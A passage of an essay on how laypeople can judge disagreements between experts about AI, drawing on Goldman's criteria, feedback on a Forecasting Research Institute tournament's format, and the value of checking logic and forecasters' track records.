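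In such cases, Goldman says a novice can still judge how the two sides perform. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence the first knows more. He warns that quick and polished answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

Months of discussion in the tournament changed few minds, so arguments may achieve little even among capable people. Several participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement partly blamed the format. They described hastily written notes that took effort to read, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question by then. Live conversation might have worked better, but most laypeople follow the AI debate through articles and social media posts, which give them even less chance to question either side.

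Non-experts can check an argument's logic themselves and look to track records for forecasts. Readers of Tyler Austin Harper's article on AI can notice the gap between its claim about understanding and its conclusion about jobs without knowing how language models work. If they want to know what next year's models will be able to do, they will usually learn more by finding out who has made accurate forecasts of this kind in the past.
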